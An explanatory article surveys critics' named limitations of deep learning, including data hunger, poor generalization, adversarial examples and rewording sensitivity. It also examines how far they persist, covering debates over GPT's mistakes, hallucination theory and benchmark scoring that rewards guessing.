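# Limitations named by deep learning skeptics that persisted into later AI models

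## What limits did the skeptics name?

Deep learning builds computer systems by fitting large networks of simple units to examples, whereas older methods had programmers write out the rules. It became prominent in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used it to set a record on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs. Nearly all the leading AI systems of 2026 are built with it. Between 2017 and 2023, several critics described faults that they thought deep learning would always have, and some also predicted that progress would stall.

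Skeptics repeatedly name six faults in deep learning systems. The systems make things up, become unreliable on long tasks, give different answers when someone rewords a question, and do badly on problems unlike the ones in their training. They also need far more data than a person does, and simple attacks defeat them. Most of the original texts describe systems much weaker than today's, so it matters exactly what the critics wrote and which systems they wrote about.

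### How the systems work

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its inputs are also numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture of a handwritten digit, and they pass through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. The last layer has one unit for each possible answer, in this case the digits 0 to 9. A network is "deep" if it has several layers between the input and the last layer.

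Training sets the network's weights, which start out random and produce worthless answers. The computer runs an example through the network and measures the error L, which is how far the output is from the right answer. It then uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the last layer, to compute ∂L/∂w for each weight w, the rate at which L would change if w changed a little. It replaces each w with w − η × ∂L/∂w, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Repeating these small steps many times is called gradient descent. A trained network usually gives right answers on its training examples, and often on new cases like them. The range of cases that the training data covers is called the training distribution, and a case beyond that range is out-of-distribution. Much of the skeptics' criticism of deep learning concerns how networks perform on out-of-distribution cases.

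A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To write, a program picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Training the network needs no human labels, because the training text already shows what comes next. OpenAI built GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) this way, and the later critiques discuss those two models. Such training favors likely text, and so favors true sentences only to the extent that they are also likely.

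Developers have since added further training stages, such as training on people's ratings of answers and on problems that a program can mark. A reasoning model is a language model trained in this way to write out long intermediate work before it answers. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. It runs inside a harness, the software that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and runs its tools. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. The critics who wrote between 2016 and 2020 had no reasoning models or agents of this kind to examine.

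### Marcus's ten concerns

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist then at New York University, wrote the best-known list. In January 2018 Marcus, in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, raised ten concerns about the method:

1. It is "data hungry", and needs thousands or millions of examples where a person can learn from a definition.
2. It is shallow and transfers poorly. Researchers at the company Vicarious took a system that had learned the video game Breakout, changed the height of the paddle, and saw it fail.
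3. It has no natural way to represent hierarchy, such as a clause inside another clause.
4. It struggles with open-ended inference, where a reader has to go beyond what the text states.
5. It is opaque, since nobody can read off what millions of weights stand for.
6. It combines badly with prior knowledge, such as Newton's laws.
7. It cannot inherently tell causation from correlation.
8. It presumes a stable world, and so suits the board game Go better than politics.
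9. It works well as an approximation, but people often cannot fully trust its answers.
10. It is hard to engineer with, because nobody can guarantee that a system will work in new circumstances.

Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far". Marcus was describing the field as it stood. He wanted to keep deep learning as "one tool among many" and combine it with symbolic systems, which are programs that work with explicit rules and variables.

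Marcus traced several of the ten limits to a single cause, which he illustrated with a small experiment from 1997. He trained simple three-layer networks to copy binary numbers, f(x) = x, using only even numbers. The networks correctly copied even numbers, including ones they had not been trained on, but when given 15 (1111 in binary) they output 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so training had only adjusted the weights of the last output unit towards producing 0, and it did not link that unit to its neighbours, which had learned to copy. Adding units and layers did not help. People who see a few of the same examples infer a rule that holds for every digit.

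Adding odd numbers to the training examples would fix this particular network. But Marcus held that the number of possible sentences in a language is unlimited, so no set of examples can cover them all. The experiment cannot show whether training on a large share of everything people have written comes close enough.

### Two arguments from principle

Marcus argued mostly from failures that researchers had seen, while Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on reasoning with probabilities, argued from what data can contain. "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting," Pearl said in 2018, and the remark became the theme of Quanta Magazine's interview *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018). Correlation runs both ways, so you can predict a storm from a falling barometer or infer from a storm that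 the barometer fell. Records of the two together do not show that pushing the needle down by hand would leave the weather unchanged. In a newspaper essay the same month, Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) wrote that learning programs could not determine whether a crowing rooster makes the sun rise.

Pearl was also "very impressed" by how many problems curve fitting had solved, which people who repeat the phrase tend to leave out. His argument applies most directly to systems that only observe. An agent that changes something and observes the result collects the kind of data Pearl found missing, and written text contains many reports of other people's experiments. The objection therefore applies less to the agents of 2026 than to an image classifier of 2018.

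The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a comparable argument about language in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined meaning as the relation between expressions and the intents people use them to convey, which lie outside language. A language model sees only the expressions, so they argued that it cannot learn this relation, however much text it gets. To illustrate, they imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns to predict their replies. The octopus can keep up small talk, and when one islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can answer "Cool idea, great job!" because similar messages drew that reply before. But when she is fleeing a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it cannot help, because it has never connected the words with actual sticks or bears.

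Bender and Koller limited the claim to systems that train on form alone. They allowed that a model might learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from unit tests, which specify what a program should output for a given input. Today's most capable models train on images and the results of running code, so the strict argument does not apply to them. It may still help explain why a model trained only on text might produce a fitting reply without understanding it.

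### Where each of the six limitations comes from

Data hunger had the strongest support in earlier research, and Marcus credited others with identifying it. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) compared a professional gamer with the Deep Q-Network, a game-playing system from the company DeepMind, on the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. The gamer had about two hours of practice, while the network had 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as well. Improved versions later reached 96% of the gamer's score but learned no more like a person. After two hours of play, one of them still scored little better than random play. The comparison measured sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A reviewer objected that it was unfair, because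 the human had years of experience of other things and the network started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said that this was their point. The contrast is weaker for language models, because they also bring earlier training to a new task.

François Chollet, a Google engineer who created the programming library Keras, gave the fullest early account of weakness on unfamiliar problems. In *The limitations of deep learning*, published in May 2017, he wrote that what a network does "quickly stops making sense if new inputs differ even slightly" from its training data. He called this local generalization, in contrast to the "extreme generalization" of people, who can cope with situations they have never met. His reasoning was geometric. Each layer smoothly bends and stretches the space of inputs a little, and training finds a combination of bends that carries the example inputs to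 the right outputs. Finding the right combination requires examples packed densely across that space. A network learning to land a rocket on the moon would need thousands or millions of trial launches, while engineers with a theory of physics need one or a few. Chollet later followed the essay with a formal definition of intelligence. The diagnosis is older than his essay, since Marcus had published the even-number result in 1998.

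As part of his ninth concern, Marcus wrote that deep learning systems are "easily fooled" by simple attacks. He credited Christian Szegedy and colleagues with noticing this first, in 2013, and added that four years later "no robust solution has been found". An adversarial input is one that an opponent chooses to make a system fail, and Chollet explained how to make one. The attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the picture, the reverse of training, nudging each pixel in whichever direction raises the score for a wrong answer. Changes too small to see can make a network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. By 2018 researchers had also done this with physical objects, lightly defacing stop signs so that a network took them for speed limit signs.

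The early evidence for sensitivity to rewording concerned a related fault, distraction. Marcus cited Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who in 2017 added an irrelevant sentence to passages in a reading test without changing the questions. Average accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus described sensitivity to rewording directly in August 2020, writing with Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), they gave GPT-3 a story in which someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." When the question came in a longer frame, with "dangerous" and "safe" as the two options, GPT-3 chose "safe". Defenders took this as proof that the model had the knowledge. Marcus and Davis replied that a user has "no way of knowing in advance which formulations" will work.

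Marcus and Davis's tests show that such failures existed, but not how common they were. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* reports all 157 tests: 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the questions to be hard and had discarded those that a game running on a version of GPT-3 already answered sensibly.

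Marcus's ten concerns do not include making things up. The systems of the time mostly sorted inputs into categories, so their errors were mostly wrong labels rather than invented facts. Chollet came close in 2017 when he noted that image-describing networks produce "completely absurd captions" for unusual pictures. In *The Next Decade in AI* (February 2020), Marcus reported that when he asked GPT-2 where some clothes were after a trip to the dry cleaner's, it answered "at my mom's house". He read this more as a failure to keep track of the world than as invention. Douglas Summers-Stay, the colleague who ran the GPT-3 tests for Marcus and Davis, described the problem clearly when he compared the model to an improvising actor: "when it doesn't know something, it will just fake it". His description covers both parts of the present-day complaint, hallucination (a false statement that a model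 presents as fact) and the lack of abstention (declining to answer, or saying that one does not know).

Of the six limitations, unreliability on long tasks is the least closely tied to the early criticisms. Lake and colleagues observed in 2016 that the Atari network had particular trouble with games that needed "temporally extended planning strategies". In 2017, Chollet listed "long-term planning" among the things out of reach for deep learning, "no matter how much data you throw at them". Both were writing about systems that could not plan at all, whereas the complaint about today's agents is that they handle most single steps well but still go wrong at some point over hours of work. This complaint is closer to a later argument about accumulating errors from Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning.

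### Diagnosis and stall forecast

These texts mix two kinds of claims. A diagnosis is a claim that a method has a particular flaw. A stall forecast is a claim that progress will slow sharply or stop, either by a certain date or before AI reaches a certain level of ability.

Lake and colleagues argued that the networks of 2016 lacked basic ingredients of human learning, such as an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds. They did not predict that progress would stall. In the same paper they wrote that "future generations of neural networks will look very different" and might come to have those ingredients. Marcus did forecast a stall, tentatively and without a date, when he wrote in his 2018 introduction that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". None of his ten concerns addresses where the field is heading.

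Marcus in one paper, and Chollet in one essay, made both kinds of claim, diagnosing a weakness and predicting a limit. Chollet diagnosed local generalization and also wrote that nobody could train a deep learning model to read a product description and produce the code for it, even with millions of paired examples. Language models now write software from such descriptions, though Chollet was speaking of the techniques current in 2017. In December of that year, Chollet added that in vision and speech "we've entered diminishing returns territory", and Marcus opened the 2018 paper with the remark.

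Marcus predicted in 2020 that unless AI systems reason over "detailed, structured, internal models of the external world", they "will forever resemble GPT-2". This forecast is hard to test because, if a later system does well, a defender can reply that it must have acquired internal models, and settling the matter would mean looking inside the network. Years later, in *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann, Marcus said that large language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns", a claim that is easier to test.

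A skeptic can be right about a flaw and still be wrong that progress will stall. The forecast follows only if the flaw will not shrink with more data and training, engineers will find no way around it, and it blocks the abilities the forecast is about. The network trained on even numbers, for example, had the flaw that Marcus described, but adding a few odd numbers to its training data would have removed the symptom. Progress could also stall because money or chips ran out, even if every diagnosis were wrong.

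## When does a limitation count as persisting?

If Marcus had added odd numbers to his 1997 network's training, one person could have called the flaw fixed, and another could have replied that the network would still fail on the next pattern missing from its examples. Both could have been right, because people who say that a flaw "persists" may mean any of five things:

1. The failure still happens at least once.
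2. Its rate on the original test has not fallen.
3. It returns on a fresh test of the same skill.
4. It still costs users something after they add tools, such as web search or a program that checks answers.
5. It happens more often than it does with people doing the same task.

One bad answer is enough to show that a failure still happens, but Bowman (2021) explained in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that this establishes little. As long as a model makes any errors, a researcher can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. A careful person could be given a zero in the same way, because even well-qualified people sometimes disagree with the majority on matters of judgement, and a test could be made only of those cases.

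Suppose a company's chatbot answers 1,000 billing questions a month and gets 200 of them (20%) wrong. A later model gets only 2% wrong, but use grows a hundredfold, to 100,000 questions a month, so it makes 2,000 errors a month, ten times as many as before. The number of errors falls only if the error rate shrinks by a larger factor than use grows.

Whether the chatbot's flaw has persisted depends on how we judge it. The failure still happens, but a customer who asks a question is a tenth as likely to get a wrong answer. If the company adds a program that catches 95% of the errors, 100 a month still reach customers, so the flaw still causes problems. If human clerks get 1% of the same questions wrong, the chatbot is still less accurate than people. If the 2% error rate was measured on questions that the developers used in training, the rate on new questions might be much higher.

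Bowman gave a real example of a flaw that shrank without disappearing. The best reading system that Jia and Liang tested in 2017 scored 81 out of 100 on ordinary questions, and 39 after they added a distracting sentence to each passage. A model from 2019 scored 89 and 69. The distraction still lowered its score by 20 points, but with the distraction it fell 31 points short of a perfect score, about half the earlier system's 61.

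### The argument over GPT's mistakes

In June 2022, Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander argued over what counts as persisting. Marcus had published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 completed badly. When a prompt put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It gave 24 as the number of cookies on four plates that held one each, and Creole as the language spoken fluently by someone who grew up in Mykonos.

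Alexander, in *My Bet*, gave nine of the failed prompts to the newest version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly they are marked, and its answers included three trophies, four cookies and fluent Greek. It still lost track of keys the speaker had left in a pub. Alexander then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and scored the newer version 4.5 out of 6. To get a wide table through a doorway, the original had proposed sawing a door in half, while the newer version proposed taking the legs off the table. The newer version still had a lawyer wear a bathing suit to court, though it added that this was not normal court attire. Alexander concluded that the next model corrects each of Marcus's examples within a year or two.

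In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that models had become more likely to get any given example right since GPT-2. But he held that the underlying problem, a lack of "cognitive models of the world", remained, so he and Davis could keep finding new failures. He offered to bet that they would find plenty in GPT-4 within a day of getting access, but Alexander declined because he also expected them to.

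Alexander and Marcus agreed that failures would still happen but disagreed about where the failure rate was heading. Alexander imagined a test containing every reasoning problem someone might ask a person. If GPT-2 got 20% of it right and GPT-3 got 40%, he saw no reason why a later model shouldn't reach 100%. In his second reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus wrote that he offered the failures as evidence for trying other approaches and had never called them proof.

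In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) repeated the full list of GPT-3 tests from 2020, although they had warned researchers against using it to measure progress. They reported that successes had risen only from 45% to 50%. The answers were less bizarre and the errors subtler, but some answers had got worse. For example, GPT-3 was asked how many frogs are on a log if six are there, two leave and three join. It had correctly answered seven in 2020 but now answered five.

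They also pointed out that Alexander had retested only prompts that GPT-3 had failed, so he could find improvement but not decline. GPT-3 chooses its words partly at random. If an unchanged model gets each prompt right half the time, it will pass about half of the prompts it failed before when they are retested. The wider re-run avoids this bias, but with only 80 tests in 2022, a difference of five points could easily be chance.

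GPT-4 came out in 2023, and *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that it answered all 15 of the prompts from Alexander's post correctly.

### Did the flaw shrink, or did someone patch the examples?

Alexander took these results to mean that the flaw itself was shrinking, but the models may instead have learned the published examples and little else. OpenAI kept its training data secret, so Marcus could not rule out that it contained his prompts. *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3?* (2022) inferred that OpenAI was paying people to clean up GPT-3's answers by hand. OpenAI had said that about 40 contractors labelled training data for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, but this does not show that anyone set out to fix particular published mistakes.

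Some informal checks provide evidence against patching. Alexander tried a similar prompt alongside each of the GPT-2 examples and found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. A commenter on the GPT-4 post rephrased a couple of the examples and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Another noted that the blog posts printed Marcus's prompts with GPT-3's wrong answers, so a model that copied them would repeat the mistakes. The checks are few, but they suggest that the models had improved on problems of this kind.

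A related flaw in image generators has been tracked for longer. They tended to mix up who was holding or wearing what. In June 2022 Alexander bet a reader that by June 2025 an image model would handle at least three of five agreed prompts, with ten attempts at each. One prompt asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, but the models of the time put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that the best models handled none of the five prompts in June 2022, two in January 2024, and all five in June 2025, each on the first try.

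In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that the models had mastered the skill, arguing that developers can always make extra training data for a known problem. He asked the winning model, GPT-4o, to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. It failed four times in a row, but it correctly drew another new scene, in which a scientist at a nightclub held up a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top.

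Marcus's failed prompt was also harder than the ones in the bet, with more characters and stranger bodies. Alexander also tried a longer prompt, which GPT-4o could not get quite right. A fresh test shows whether a model learned the skill or only the old examples, but it has to be about as hard as the original. If the critic makes the prompts harder every year, the failures will continue even as the models improve. Marcus predicted that clear counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and that may well be true even of a model that handles every prompt people tried in 2022.

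### Who chooses the complaints?

People still complain in 2026 that AI makes things up and goes wrong on long tasks. Anyone who starts from today's complaints and looks for early critics who made them will conclude that the critics were right, because this search leaves out the complaints that faded.

Published examples have a similar bias. Davis described his results in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022) as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", and said he had left out about ten correct answers to variants of one story. Old results also stay in circulation after newer models replace the ones tested. Bowman looked at ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models, and none covered a model released after the summer of 2019, so a reader of such papers would compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones.

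One way around the problem is to score everything a critic wrote. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) attempts this with Marcus's newsletter, according to a summary. It used Claude and ChatGPT to score 2,218 claims published since May 2022, and found him right more often than wrong on those the evidence could settle. But the claims cover companies and the industry as well as the technology, and a simple count gives minor claims the same weight as major ones.

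Marcus's ten concerns from 2018 make a better sample because he listed them before anyone could know which would last. People still commonly complain that models need too much data, transfer poorly to new problems and are easily fooled. The other seven concerns vary in how well they still apply.

Three of the limitations Marcus named have largely disappeared in practice. He thought deep learning had no natural way to handle hierarchy, but language models now write long programs full of nested expressions. Good output does not strictly refute him, because he was describing how networks represent structure internally. He also wrote that no deep learning system came close to human accuracy on open-ended inference. As far as he knew, nobody had even tried to use deep learning to answer questions that depend on prior knowledge, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Chatbots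 now answer such questions routinely.

Causation and the changing world are harder to judge. As an example of causation, Marcus wrote that a system can easily learn that taller children know more words, but less easily represent that growing up causes both. A current model can explain this, but so do many texts, so its answer does not show how it would do on a case nobody has written about. For the changing world, he cited Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu from people's searches and missed the peak of the 2013 season. A language model's weights still do not change when the world does, so developers retrain it or connect it to a search engine.

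The remaining two limitations, opacity and the difficulty of engineering, persist. Researchers can identify some of what happens inside a large model but cannot fully trace most of its answers back through its weights. Developers cannot guarantee that a new version will do everything the old one did, as the sum about the frogs showed.

### When tests flatter the models

Other biases make the models look better than they are. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a test of common sense. It uses pairs of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", where changing "large" to "small" changes what "it" refers to. Guessing gets half the answers right. No system did much better in a 2016 competition, but by 2019 one had reached 90%.

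*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2022) concluded that a program can solve Winograd schemas without having common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis of this in 2011, predicting that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence. Because his warning came years before a model passed the test, skeptics who rejected the test afterward look less like bad losers.

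Once models pass a test, researchers usually replace it with a harder one. If a later model is worse at the old skill, nobody notices, and the record still shows a pass. Dropping old tests can also make models look worse, because most of the tests still in use are ones that models have yet to pass.

Test questions also leak into training data, since many are on the web. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) searched for 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and found 13.8% of them online with their answers. They also hid one wrong option in each question and asked six models to supply it. The models produced the exact wording 14% of the time on average, which suggests that they had seen many of the questions before, although some options are easy to guess from the others. Reddy and Karmakar used a formula to estimate that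 the leaks add about four percentage points to scores, rather than measuring the effect directly. The models were also no longer among the best, and one scored only 29% on a set of the original questions, which may reflect a fault in the testing.

Keeping some test questions private prevents them from leaking into training data. Davis wrote 60 more Winograd schemas in 2015 and has never published them, so a model that does well on the public set but badly on those 60 has probably learned the public questions rather than the skill they are meant to test.

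## Do language models still make things up?

Language models still make things up, but the best models of late 2026 have learned far more facts than those of a year earlier, and some rarely guess. Larger models and more training text help mostly by adding to those facts. Whether a model guesses or declines to answer when it lacks a fact depends more on what developers reward, and the leading models differ greatly in how often they guess.

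### How training produces false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Next-word training explains this fairly well. A model is trained on a huge number of sentences in which a date follows "was born on", so it learns to put a date there. Nothing about a person's name predicts the birthday, so the model can learn the right date only from text that states it. Country capitals appear often in the training text, and models seldom get them wrong. A birthday that appears in only one obituary has little effect on the weights, and one that never appears has none. The model then spreads its probability over many plausible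 dates, and the program that writes the answer picks one, producing a sentence that reads exactly like a true statement.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) turned this into a lower limit on the error rate, and the 2025 paper extended it to cover questions and "I don't know" answers. The limit uses an idea that goes back to Alan Turing, which is to estimate how much remains unseen from how much has been seen only once. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be a new species is also about a fifth. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there only once, then about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new to the model, and it should get at least roughly that share wrong.

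The full result, which holds with 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20% and 100 million examples, the second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, leaving 18% minus δ.

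The last term, δ, measures the error in the model's confidence as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely and the share of real text those statements make up. Next-word training tends to make δ small because closing this gap improves the model's predictions. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts text very poorly and has a large δ.

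Kalai and colleagues derive the limit from a more general argument, in which they use the language model to sort true statements from false ones. They start with a set that is half true statements and half random false ones, and label a statement true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. If a tenth of the possible false statements pass, the model gives each of those E/10 statements a probability above 1/E, so it must produce false statements at least 10% of the time. These sorting errors make up only 5% of the set, since half of it is true. A similar step covers true statements that the model wrongly rejects. The model's rate of false output is therefore at least about twice its rate of sorting errors, less small corrections, so a model that cannot separate true birthdays from false ones will also generate false ones.

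All this applies to base models, which are trained only to predict the next word, and to facts that follow no pattern. Some false answers have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 also said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, although the question included the word. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

### When does guessing pay?

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and to some extent it does, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on encourage guessing. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − L(1 − p) points on average, so it scores better than "I don't know" only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

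Most tests don't penalize wrong answers, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Even a randomly guessed birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A guess with a 60% chance of being right then loses 0.6 points on average, instead of earning 0.6 points as it would without the penalty.

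Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how such scoring can hide errors by comparing two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model scores higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, the older model scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4.

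*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in Nature, tests a simple remedy on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced right ones, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues propose including the marking scheme in the question. When they did this, the smaller GPT-5 model that had often abstained became more accurate than o4-mini, because it could guess when the scheme did not penalize wrong answers.

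The arithmetic shows that ordinary tests reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from that reward, because developers train on many other things, including people's ratings of answers. OpenAI itself writes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

### What the "inevitable" theorems prove

A separate line of work is often cited as proof that the problem can never go away. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) used Georg Cantor's nineteenth-century method for comparing infinite sets. The argument can be laid out as a table with a row for every possible language model and a column for every possible prompt. The correct answer to the first prompt is defined as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second prompt as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model is then wrong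 about at least one prompt. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

The proof is sound, but it defines hallucination very broadly. Any failure to match the correct answer counts, including not finishing a calculation that would take longer than the model has. The "truth" in the proof is also a function constructed to contradict the models' answers. The theorem guarantees that some such function exists, but it does not show how often a model will misstate a drug dose or a date.

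Failing on infinitely many prompts also need not matter much in practice. There are infinitely many prompts longer than a million words, and a model could fail on all of them without most users noticing. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proved that with enough good training data and a suitable method, the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily small, even though the model still fails on infinitely many prompts. They did not show that any real training set is good enough. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, calls the inevitability results existence proofs that give no estimate of how much failure to expect.

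The theorems also don't rule out abstention. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their proof applies once the model answers some question outside its training data. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does calculations with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It makes nothing up, but few people would find it useful.

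Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, looked for the simplest property that makes hallucination unavoidable. They identified it as innovation, their term for the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. In their setting, only a model that says new things can hallucinate, and it almost certainly will, even with more training data. But the result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is close to right for strangers' birthdays but quite wrong for arithmetic, where a model can correctly add two numbers whose sum appears nowhere in its training text. So the theorem, like the limit based on facts seen once, is most worrying for isolated facts.

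### How often do current models do it?

The rate at which models make things up depends on the questions and on what the rate is divided by. AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, reports the numbers behind this rate separately. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and science (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and kept those that were hard for leading models. For example, models had to give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

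The models get no search or other tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coal question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Three measures follow:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it runs from −100 to 100.
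- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, which is what a program would score by refusing every question. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not get right, and Grok 4 to 64%.

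A year later the scores are much higher. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, lowering most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right, which is about 12/21, or 57%. Rounding in the published figures could put the rate anywhere from 51% to 63%.

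Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, giving wrong answers to about 4% of the questions it doesn't get right. Its accuracy must be well below Fable's, because its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) is outside the top three and so can be at most 64. If Carbon gets c% right, it gets 0.04 × (100 − c)% wrong, so c is at most about 65.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate |
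|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (November 2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (November 2025) | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1, late 2026) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1, late 2026) | at most 65 | 1 to 4 | at least 33 | 4% |

Carbon gives at least 14 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Fable, but also roughly ten fewer wrong ones. If Carbon's accuracy is as high as 65%, it is the better choice when a wrong answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If its accuracy is only 50%, a wrong answer would have to do more than about 2.9 times as much harm. Someone checking drug interactions might well prefer Carbon, while someone looking for leads to check might prefer Fable.

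The table also shows why the hallucination rate can mislead. Fable's rate is higher than the 48% that Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported for Claude 4.1 Opus. Yet Fable gave far fewer wrong answers, even though its question set excluded the easiest questions. A model that gets 40 questions right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30 has a hallucination rate of 50%. If it then learns the answers to the 30 questions it abstained on, its rate rises to 100%, although it makes no new mistakes.

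A model can also give a wrong answer without bluffing. This test deducts one point for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above half. Even a model that judged its own chances perfectly would get some of those answers wrong. Of the questions Fable answered either correctly or incorrectly, it got about 87% right. But it still stated something false on about one in eight of these hard questions, after instructions to answer only if confident.

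A model's breadth of knowledge is fairly separate from its ability to recognize when it can't answer. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the test, at 8%. According to OpenAI, this can happen because a model with no knowledge of Māori, for example, can simply say so, while one with a little has to estimate how reliable its answers are.

### Do models have any sign that they do not know?

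A model can abstain only if something in its calculations separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in ten small open models. Just before each model wrote its first word, they compared the score of the most likely word for starting an answer with the score of the most likely word for starting a reply like "I don't know". When they paired an answerable question with an unanswerable one, the scores favored answering more strongly for the answerable question about 81% of the time. Still, the models favored answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

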